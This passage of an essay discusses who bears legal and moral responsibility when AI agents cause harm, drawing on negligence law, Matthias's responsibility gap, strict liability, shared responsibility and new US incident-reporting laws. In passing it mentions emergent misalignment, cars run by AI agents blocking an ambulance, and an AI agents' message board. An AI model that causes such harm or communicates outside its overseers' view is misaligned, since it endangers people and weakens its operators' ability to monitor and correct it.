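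OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, which suggests that it had considered this kind of harm. The attempt does not prove that its safeguards were inadequate, and punishing companies for taking precautions would be a bad result. The court would need evidence about what better isolation and monitoring would have cost and whether they would have worked.

The reply that every major laboratory faces the problem could help either side, because it suggests that the problem is hard to solve but also that it was well known. Following common practice is also not a complete defence in negligence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time.

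The EU's newest prohibition also concerns a kind of outcome. A provider cannot sell a system if making the banned sexual images is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This applies even if the provider did not intend the outcome or foresee the particular prompts that produce it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004, in *The responsibility gap*, that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. His argument can be set out like this:

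1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns in use can change the rules it acts on, so its maker and operator cannot, even in principle, fully predict its later behaviour.
3. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. So for some of the harm that such machines do, nobody is responsible.

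Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The argument is valid, but premises 1 and 2 seem to need different kinds of prediction. The second is plausible if it means predicting particular acts. The first is plausible only if "know enough" means something weaker, such as knowing what kinds of harm are likely. Someone who lights a campfire in a dry forest cannot predict which trees will burn, but we still blame them for the fire.

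The reply from *duties of care* builds on this by holding the maker responsible for its decision to release the machine and for how carefully it tested and restricted it. This covers most cases, but not all. A company that had caused harm through emergent misalignment a year before Betley and colleagues reported it might have taken all reasonable care. A company that caused such harm today, without having checked for the effect, would have a much weaker excuse.

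*Strict liability* can cover the remaining cases. The law has long made the keepers of wild animals pay for the harm the animals do, even if the keepers were careful. If the makers of learning machines have to pay for unforeseen harm, they also have a reason to limit what the machines can affect. But in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people will still want to punish someone when a robot causes serious harm, and that there may be no suitable person to punish. Strict liability would therefore compensate victims but still leave the problem of finding someone to blame. Perhaps that is acceptable, since we do not always find someone to blame for an accident. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's separate suit, which concerns ChatGPT, relies on both negligence and strict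 liability.

Another reply is that responsibility can be shared. Luciano Floridi argued in *Faultless responsibility* (2016) that many people's actions can together cause harm even if none is wrong by itself, and that everyone in the network that caused the harm should bear responsibility by default. This fits emergent behaviour well, as in Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment, where the cars blocked the ambulance although neither driver broke its own rules.

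Responsibility can be shared among so many people that it no longer affects anyone's behaviour. If 200 people each bear half a percent of it, none of them has much reason to act. The Product Liability Directive avoids this problem for compensation by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for blame.

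Dividing responsibility also requires evidence of who knew what, and when. New American state laws should provide some of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. The agents' message board lasted only days, so an annual audit could find something similar only if the developer had kept the messages.
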